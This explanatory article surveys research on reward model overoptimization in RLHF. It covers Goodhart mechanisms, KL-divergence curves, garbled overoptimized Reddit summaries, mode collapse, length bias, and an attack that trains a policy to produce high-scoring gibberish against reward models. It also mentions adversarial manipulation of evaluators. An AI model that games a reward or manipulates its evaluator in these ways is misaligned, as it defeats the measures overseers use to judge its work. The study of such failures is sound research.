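# What language models do when they are optimized too far against a reward model

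## How can a model's score rise while its real quality falls?

In one part of a chatbot's training, the chatbot writes answers, a program called a reward model rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that highly rated answers become more likely. The rating is only an estimate of how well an answer gives people what they want. At first the answers improve as the ratings rise, but if training continues long enough, the ratings can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

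### Policy, reward model and distance

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers who train one by reward call it the policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into responses. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a single score based on the prompt. Next, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads the responses at this last stage, which makes the method affordable but leaves the scores unchecked.

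RLHF does improve models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained with RLHF to one with 175 billion trained without it. The puzzle is why more of the same training should undo those gains.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the top one, so a larger n means harder optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the outcome to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value. The top scorer among a thousand responses is probably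 good, but its score is probably also too high, and this overestimate grows with n.

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The gold reward is whatever an experimenter treats as the truth, which may be human judgement, a correct answer or, often, the score of a larger reward model.

Researchers also measure how far a policy has moved from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the trained policy writes, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. If every response that the trained policy writes is e (about 2.7) times as probable as it was at the start, the divergence is 1 nat.

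For best-of-n a short calculation gives the figure. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary draw lands anywhere with equal chance, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. With n = 60,000 it gives 10.0, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound rather than an exact value. Its counterexample is a model that can only answer 0 or 1, with equal probability. Best-of-n soon picks the better digit nearly every time, and the true divergence never passes 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing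 with n. The formula is close to exact for long answers, where the same text rarely comes up twice.

### The founding experiment

Measuring a fall in true quality takes many human judgements throughout optimization, and for years the expense kept anyone from charting it carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which colleagues at OpenAI had built for the instruction-following model InstructGPT, and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the measure of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

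Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward, which they did not use in the optimization. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Larger proxies gave higher peaks in gold reward. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's choices. A policy of 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize faster than the smaller one. It peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They tried only those two policy sizes, so the evidence for this last finding is limited.

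Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve to each method:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both values depend on the method and the proxy, and for both methods β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. Zero on the gold scale is the average score of the starting policy's responses, and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores.

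Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope at the origin is infinite, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

### Where the curves turn

Each peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where its value is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mislabels this distance, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) Gold reward returns to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance.

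For reinforcement learning, the derivative of the gold reward is α − β log d − β. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), e times the peak distance. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the factors of 2 and e in distance become 4 and about 7.4 in KL divergence. Beyond these zero points, the optimized policy writes worse answers, by the gold standard, than the unoptimized policy.

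This example uses α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from the experiment. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = 1.5, or 2.25 nats, which takes about 25 samples and gives a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. The gain falls to 0.28 at 1,000 samples and to zero at about 22,000. At 60,000, the chosen answers score 0.10 below an ordinary draw. With the same values in the other formula, gold reward peaks at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48, and the gain returns to zero only at about 403 nats.

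The two halves of the example do not show which method is better, because real coefficients differ between the methods. They do show how differently the methods use KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues also found in their data. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy because it can only choose among that policy's own samples. Reinforcement learning changes the policy repeatedly, and some of the change is unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. The two methods look much more alike when their results are plotted against proxy reward.

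### Why the gold reward falls

The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward only approximates what people want.

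Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues sort their results by a taxonomy that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant drew up in 2018. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances:

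expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real. That is a disappointment but never a decline. With normally distributed gold reward and noise, expected gold reward goes up whenever proxy reward does, however hard anyone optimizes. Some other mechanism has to produce the fall. (A close relative, causal Goodhart, arises when a feature merely accompanies quality without producing it. Gao and colleagues expect it to look much like the regressional kind in their data.)

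"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" expects extremal Goodhart to account for most of the fall in quality and most of β. A reward model learns from a certain range of responses, and optimization pushes the policy outside that range, where the learned pattern no longer holds. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This explanation is an interpretation rather than a separate finding, but it fits the fact that β shrinks as proxy reward models grow, since a larger network plausibly handles unfamiliar text better.

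In adversarial Goodhart, a policy actively manipulates its evaluator. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The formulas are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a much stronger system would do.

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n under it never does systematic harm. Khalaf and colleagues list four courses that true reward can take as optimization increases: it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline first and recover later. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors are concentrated in the responses that optimization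 favours.

### What the scores leave out

The 2022 experiment reports its results mostly as numbers and shows little of the text the models wrote. According to a footnote, optimized policies in related experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. The only samples are in an appendix, which prints best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

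With ten sampled answers to the riddle, the one with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", which is right and has a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, the winner is a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the gold score falls to −0.34, as expected. But with 30,000 samples, the winner is a definition of a pothole, and its gold score is 0.55, higher than the sponge's. One riddle proves little, and Gao and colleagues note that single questions follow the trend less cleanly than averages do. Still, the gold standard, which is also a reward model with its own quirks, rated a wrong answer above the right one here.

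The paper's curves show the gap between the proxy and its labels. But a synthetic experiment cannot measure the gap between the labels and what people actually intend, which arises, for instance, when human raters pick a response that merely looks right. The paper names this as its main limitation.

### Newer measurements

The objection about the gold standard is weaker where answers are simply right or wrong. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning and checked its answers for correctness. The proxy reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Because no gold model was involved, this is very clear evidence that reward and quality can diverge, though it comes from a single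 task.

A model's real quality can also fall when its reward comes from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer, rather than from the usual kind of reward model. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy reward from the rubrics and the gold reward from a separate benchmark rose together until about step 240. Gold reward peaked there at 31.2% and was lower after another 360 steps of training, while proxy reward kept rising to 72%.

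Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar fall in creative writing, using language models as judges. One policy reached a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale (the kind that ranks chess players by their wins), then fell to 501 by step 460. The gold standard was again a learned model, this time trained on Reddit votes. More surprisingly, judges that answered straight away trained policies with higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings, even though judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. In either case, a judge's accuracy on familiar text was a poor guide to how well it performs once a policy is optimized against it, as one would expect from the extremal account.

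Sometimes gold reward levels off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, yet gold reward stayed close to its peak. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which is broadly consistent with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. A plateau like this is not strictly overoptimization, because nothing got worse, but developers who use such penalties could easily release a model whose score greatly overstates its improvement.

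How far can one safely optimize, then? Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons behind the proxy but found no tidy law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper of September 2026, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

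√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. With plenty of data and little optimization, more optimization helps. Once the amount of optimization, K, passes the log of the number of comparisons, M (give or take a constant), the comparisons hold no more usable information, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Each extra nat of useful optimization therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. This makes adding data a slow way to improve safety, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises √log M by only 40%.

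They derived the law from a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a bell curve and a policy picks among them with limited information. They then tested how the law depends on M. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n used up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats. The square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with error-free labels, and 95% to 96% when about a third of the labels were flipped. The abstract gives only the higher range. For the smallest proxies, a plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

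The law describes how high real quality can rise but not how it falls after the peak, so it adds to the 2022 curves without replacing them. It also shares their main weakness, since the experiment involved neither human preferences nor policy training. Even the second optimization method that Aouad and colleagues tried only reweighted a fixed pool of responses.

### Telling one failure from another

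A half-point drop in gold reward could reflect a wrong answer, such as "a pothole" in response to a riddle, or a sound answer that is three times longer than is useful. Three tests help to distinguish these failures.

Some of these failures are harder for a reader to notice than others. Anyone who reads the tornado answer knows that it is wrong. But an invented court ruling in a confident legal memo looks exactly like a real one, so readers will discover the error only if they look the ruling up.

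These failures differ in how much they harm the reader. Padding wastes a minute, but a false statement about a drug dose can do far more harm, even if it is short and well written.

Over-optimization may damage the form of a model's replies, their truth or the reader's interests, and one can suffer without the others. For example, a reply can be accurate in every sentence and still serve its reader badly by encouraging a plan the reader should drop. The kind of damage matters for value fragility, the thesis that strongly optimizing slightly wrong values loses nearly everything of worth. A gold reward below zero shows only that a policy has become worse than its starting point, which may have been a usable model. How much this supports the thesis depends heavily on whether the answers got worse in style or in truth.

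Researchers measured gold reward in the experiments above, though in Wang and colleagues' runs it mostly held steady rather than falling. For many familiar habits of deployed chatbots, nobody has published such a measurement. A model that opens every reply with praise may have learned to do so from an overoptimized reward model, but it may also have copied the habit from example answers in its training data or may be following its developer's written instructions, and the habit looks the same in each case.

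## What does the text look like when optimization is pushed to the extreme?

Researchers have published very few samples from policies they knew were badly overoptimized. The best set is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI paper that trained policies to condense Reddit posts into fewer than 48 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). The researchers optimized several policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily. Paid labellers, rather than a larger reward model, then compared the results with reference summaries written by the original posters. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with heavier optimization, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

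The printed samples come from a policy 250 nats away from its starting point, whereas the two policies behind the paper's main results had moved only 14 and 18 nats. At 250 nats, a typical summary is more than 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable as it was before training, so the starting policy would in practice never have written it.

### Eight summaries, one template

One Reddit user's landlord had not repaired a broken fridge after a month. The optimized summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then describes this as "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally thoght wise?" and ends with "want change this dumbass shitty ass landlord behavior now please pls halp".

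The other seven samples follow much the same pattern: an accusation, a list of harms, an insult and a plea. All eight contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", some spelling of "thoghtwise", and the words "dumbass" and "pls". Six use "stubbornly", six mention an attempted compromise, and four misspell "postpones" as "postponees". All are 30 to 34 words long, while the reference summaries range from 15 to 64 words.

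| Reference summary | What the optimized summary keeps | What it drops, adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| A man of 28 in San Jose wants to learn gymnastics | His age and the hobby | Drops San Jose; he now puts the hobby off, citing logistics, and his studies suffer |
| The writer left a password on a work computer, and a replacement watches Netflix all day | A workplace and the word "replacement" | Drops the password and Netflix; an employee now postpones a replacement |
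| People keep asking about old scars, and the writer wants to stop them politely | The scars and the questions | The scars now come from self-harm, and the insult falls on the writer's own behaviour |
| A roommate charges her guest rent without telling the writer and won't share it | The pocketed rent | The guest becomes a roommate; adds a compromise offer |
| A landlord has left a fridge broken for a month | The landlord, the fridge and the delay | Adds a compromise offer and damage to the lease |
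| A girlfriend still talks to her ex and is open about it | The talks with the ex | Drops her openness |
| A girlfriend covers her tracks on social networks | A girlfriend and a norm of openness | She now snoops through personal belongings |
| Someone laid off a year ago, and in debt, wants the motivation to find work | The lack of a job | Drops the layoff and the debt; a "kid" with a "selfish/lazy attitude" now puts off working, citing medical reasons |

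Stiennon and colleagues concede that these summaries are long, poor and full of oddities, but say they still reflect "the rough gist of the post". Their own definition of quality offers a way to test this, since it measures how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read nothing else. The summaries about the fridge, the rent, the ex and the scars do convey the gist, and the gymnastics one does so loosely. The job-seeker's summary conveys only part of it, because it mentions the unemployment but not the cause. The Netflix summary fails, since nobody could work out from it what had happened. The summary about the secretive girlfriend also fails, because it says she pries when the post says she hides things. The misspellings would make any reader wary, but they wouldn't reveal that particular error.

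The paper's supplement prints the reference summaries beside the samples but leaves out the full posts, so a detail that looks invented in any of these samples may be accurate. The person with the scars, for example, may well have written about self-harm. The attempted compromises are less likely to be accurate, because six unrelated posters would all have had to offer one, including a job-seeker with no obvious opponent.

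### Where the plea for help may come from

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was better by design. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 93% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 97% of the time. Both also scored a post's real title above a random other title at least 97% of the time. A policy that wrote about the wrong subject would therefore have lost a lot of reward, which may be why the samples still mentioned the landlord and the fridge.

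The larger reward model did not do better on every test. It scored a title above the same title printed twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller one. Both were also biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time (66% in the supplement).

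The test relevant to the plea used posts from r/tifu, a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The experimenters added "What should I do?" to a copy of each reference summary. This makes the summary less faithful, so the original should score higher. It did 74.5% of the time with the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, but only 34.3% of the time with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the added question raised the smaller model's score in roughly two cases out of three.

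The training data may explain this. More than 60% of the posts came from two forums about relationships, where people mostly want advice. Under the labellers' instructions, a summary with good coverage should match the post's purpose, for example asking for advice. In many comparisons, then, the summary that ended with a question was probably the better one. A small reward model could easily learn to reward the question without learning that the post had to ask for advice. A strongly optimized policy would then exaggerate the question wherever it could, as extremal Goodhart predicts, and end up writing "pls halp". All eight optimized summaries end by begging, though only four of the eight reference summaries contain a question.

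This evidence is only suggestive, because the r/tifu test may have used a different reward model from the one the overoptimized policy was trained against. That policy was trained against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on about three quarters of the final set of comparisons. The main results use a later model of the same size, and the supplement does not specify which of the two was tested on r/tifu. Models trained on overlapping data would probably share the flaw, but nobody has shown that these two did.

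There is no comparable test for the insults and misspellings. The labellers' instructions listed matching the style of the original post as one mark of a good summary, though at the bottom of the list, so slang may have earned some reward for that reason, but this is a guess.

### Every story ends at a wedding

The summary template leaves a blank for the subject because the reward model scored each summary together with its post. A reward for cheerful text is less likely to depend on what came before. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) describes a GPT policy that OpenAI researchers accidentally overoptimized against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever opening they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party, usually through a plausible sequence of events. At least once, though, the policy closed the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

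This probably happened because the reward model classified weddings as happy with more confidence than other happy events. A wedding would then be the top-scoring continuation of nearly any story, including one about a lawsuit or a fishing trip.

The account comes second-hand from Janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI company Conjecture, who places the episode in Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. Christiano led the team that worked on RLHF there, and his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* dates his departure to the start of 2021, so the episode must have happened before then. One published project fits the description, though nothing confirms that the wedding policy came from it. In a post on fine-tuning GPT-2, OpenAI describes training a 774-million-parameter model to continue book passages in a positive tone, using people's choices among four samples at a time. No first-hand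 report with sample stories seems to exist, so outsiders cannot check how often the weddings appeared or how far the policy had moved from its start. The case illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence of how common it is.

### How a policy collapses onto one output

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. The policy concentrates its probability on one response, or one pattern of response, and loses the others. Ordinary reward maximization leads to this because the reward model scores each response by itself, so the policy gains nothing from variety. If one response scores even slightly higher than the rest, the policy with the highest expected reward writes that response every time.

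The usual brake is the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included one partly to keep the policy near text that the reward model had seen, and partly to deter collapse onto a single mode. Write r for the reward model's score, π for the probability of a response y under the trained policy, π₀ for its probability under the starting policy, and λ for the weight of the penalty. Training then maximizes the average of

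r(y) − λ log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Up to a constant, this average equals −λ times the KL divergence between π and a particular target distribution. It is therefore largest when the policy matches the target exactly:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

If two summaries are equally probable at the start and one scores a single point higher, the best policy with λ = 1 writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often. With λ = 0.05, the weight in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the ratio is e²⁰, or about 485 million to one. With a penalty this weak, the best policy almost always writes the higher-scoring summary, even though the small difference in score may be an error. A real training run can stop well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

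Besides losing randomness, a collapsed model can return to its usual answer after someone edits the text partway through. Janus asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, whether bugs are real. The model answered that there was no one answer and that each individual must decide. Janus then changed a sentence in the middle of the answer and let the model continue. The continuation fit the change for a while but usually drifted back to the same ending, once word for word. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, did not restore a normal range of answers. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

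Janus originally blamed RLHF for all this, including in the post's title. Several credible sources later told Janus that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and the post now opens with a correction and an apology. So a collapsed model is not necessarily an overoptimized one. Stiennon and colleagues measured a fall in the quality of their summaries, but no one measured one in text-davinci-002's answers.

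### Gibberish with high scores

Even the worst of these texts are recognizable as language. They may not be the texts the reward models would have scored highest, because a policy finds only what its training leads it to. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, April 2026) searches for high-scoring text without requiring it to be language.

In one experiment, researchers trained an attacking policy and scrambled its output before the reward model saw it. Language models handle text as a series of numbered tokens, and a fixed mapping replaced each token the attacker produced with another. In one version, the researchers kept the numbers the same but decoded them with a different model's vocabulary. In the other, they shuffled the vocabulary at random once, before training. The reward model then scored the scrambled text as an answer to the original prompt, and reinforcement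 learning adjusted the attacker to raise that score. The training used no KL penalty, and the attack needed no access to the reward model's inner workings.

Zhang and colleagues attacked two reward models, one built on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models pick the better answer. The attacker trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users, then answered 100 other prompts eight times each for the evaluation. For comparison, the researchers also scored strings of random tokens and answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.

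| Text | Llama reward model: mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen reward model: mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's answer repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75 on the Llama reward model, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

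The reward models gave the gibberish high scores but random tokens low ones, so they do not simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Shuffling the vocabulary did not produce the high scores by itself either. Before training, output with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama reward model, and only about 1% of responses beat GPT-5's. The high-scoring strings are rare, and finding them took a long search guided by the scores.

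There are two reasons to doubt that ordinary RLHF could end up in the same place. First, a policy learns only from responses that it writes. One that starts from fluent English will almost never write a long string of code fragments, so the algorithm will have no high score to reinforce. Second, shorter stretches of gibberish score poorly. When Zhang and colleagues truncated some of the gibberish, the shortest pieces had negative scores, and even at 1,792 tokens the average was only about 7, well below GPT-5's. It jumped above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. A fluent policy that began to insert such fragments would probably lose reward long before it gained any. The mapping removes this difficulty because it turns the attacker's most natural sentences into gibberish, so the search starts there.

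The KL penalty is the other obstacle. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of 1 in 150, or about 5 nats per token. A policy that always produced this string would be about 10,000 nats from the starting policy, and with λ = 0.05 the penalty would be more than 500 points. The best gibberish scored an average of 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. The penalty and the scores are on different scales, so their exact ratio means little, but the gap is very wide. Without a penalty, the only obstacle is the difficulty of finding the string.

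All this is inference, because Zhang and colleagues report no run without the mapping. The inference would be wrong if a series of texts, each slightly odder and scoring slightly higher than the last, led from fluent English to the gibberish. Shorter series of this kind do exist. Stiennon and colleagues' policy also began with fluent summaries, and after reinforcement learning it produced "thoghtwise".

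## Why do answers get longer?

Longer answers are a milder and far more common result of training on human preferences than garbled words like "thoghtwise". A developer who saw such a word would stop the training, but longer answers don't look like a fault at first. When people compare two answers, they prefer the longer one somewhat more often than not, probably because it has room for more facts and examples. A reward model trained on those comparisons learns to score length itself as a sign of quality. Training against that reward model then makes the policy's answers longer, even after the extra text has stopped being useful.

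### A slight edge, multiplied

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked length through each of these steps, using 7-billion-parameter policies and three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people judged answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on the Stack Exchange forums determined which technical answers were preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote the "better" replies when prompted for more helpful ones and the "worse" replies when prompted for less helpful ones, with no human judges.

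| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer wins in the training comparisons | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
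| Win rate over the starting policy, ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference for longer answers in the top row is small, but optimization can greatly amplify it. A reward model learns scores whose differences match the log-odds of people's choices. If length were all it had learned from WebGPT, it would score the longer answer in a pair log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, higher. The experiment used a KL penalty with a weight λ of 0.04. If two answers were equally probable at the start, the best policy under this penalty would write the longer one e^(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300, times as often as the shorter one. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a real reward model learns other things too, so the figure only shows how much a weak preference could grow.

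The reward models also relied on length more than the labels justified. On WebGPT, the reward model matched the human choice 61.5% of the time, less than six points better than a rule of always picking the longer answer. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap in score between the two answers in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little from them. It became confident mostly on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always given the longer answer a higher score than the shorter one people chose. Length is easier to detect than accuracy, which takes some knowledge of the subject to judge, so a few easy pairs can dominate what the reward model learns.

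The labels are only part of the problem, because balancing them does not always solve it. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked very well on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than those of the starting policy, and simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, though, the reward model trained on the balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

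### How much of the improvement is length?

To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the reward before and after training within each group. Answers in the same group are close in length, so length can explain very little of any improvement within it. On WebGPT, these improvements made up 2% of the total gain in reward, so nearly all the gain came from the shift to longer answers.

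The 2% figure is uncertain because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few length groups held many answers from both before and after training. In a second run, a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15.1%. With either figure, length accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, but less than half on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the maximum length.

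They then removed the learned reward model altogether and rewarded policies only for coming close to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

When language models judged the answers in place of people, the length-rewarded policies did about as well against the starting policy as the ordinary ones did (last two rows of the table). A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Those answers were longer than the ones from the length-rewarded policies.

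Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference, because it discourages easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. Their runs without the penalty are consistent with this. On WebGPT and RLCD, the answers were even longer, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

The result raises doubts about RLHF as practised in 2023, because a sophisticated reward model did no better on average than a word count. It also counts against the view that length is pure padding. None of these runs showed a fall in quality, so they are evidence of what the reward models rewarded, not of overoptimization in the strict sense.

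### Rewriting one feature at a time

Long answers tend to differ from short ones in many ways besides length, so a correlation between length and reward could have some other cause. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one feature and keep the rest roughly the same. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

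For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an ordinary answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make should appear in both and cancel out. They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

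They fed the pairs to four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, and to three commercial language models acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Let m be 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise, and let h be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

- skew = (1/N) Σ m, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version
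- miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|, the share of pairs in which the model and the majority disagree

A reward model should score the longer answer higher as often as people choose it. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The reward models must therefore have contradicted the majority in at least about 26% of pairs, the difference between the two rates.

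The reward models had a much stronger preference for structure, choosing the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. But people chose it about as often, so the models disagreed with them least on this feature, at around 15%. A strong preference alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model is wrong. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50% each. Averaged over the five features, the reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

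Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices, and found an average correlation of +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. This understates the difference, because people on average mildly disliked the features that the models rewarded.

The human votes are less reliable for length than for anything else in the study. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, and leaves out ties and three-way splits. For length, the rate was 71.9% over 89 pairs, which means only 14 votes were unanimous, fewer than you would expect from three people flipping coins. Part of the measured disagreement must therefore be noise in the human votes, and even an excellent reward model would have contradicted many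 of them. The comparison of 60.1% with 33.7% is more reliable, because random votes would pull the human figure towards 50%, and 33.7% is well below that.

The rewriter also did not always follow its instruction to change only the length. In the paper's example, a one-line answer on the benefits of exercise becomes a long sentence that adds jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. A reader might want those details, so pairs like this one test the effect of added information as well as added length.

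The training data offer only a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. But length correlated with human choices about as strongly in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually chose the shorter answer. A simple imbalance in the labels is therefore unlikely to have caused the length bias in these reward models. The balanced RLCD data also suggest that a reward model can rely on length even when longer answers do not win more often.

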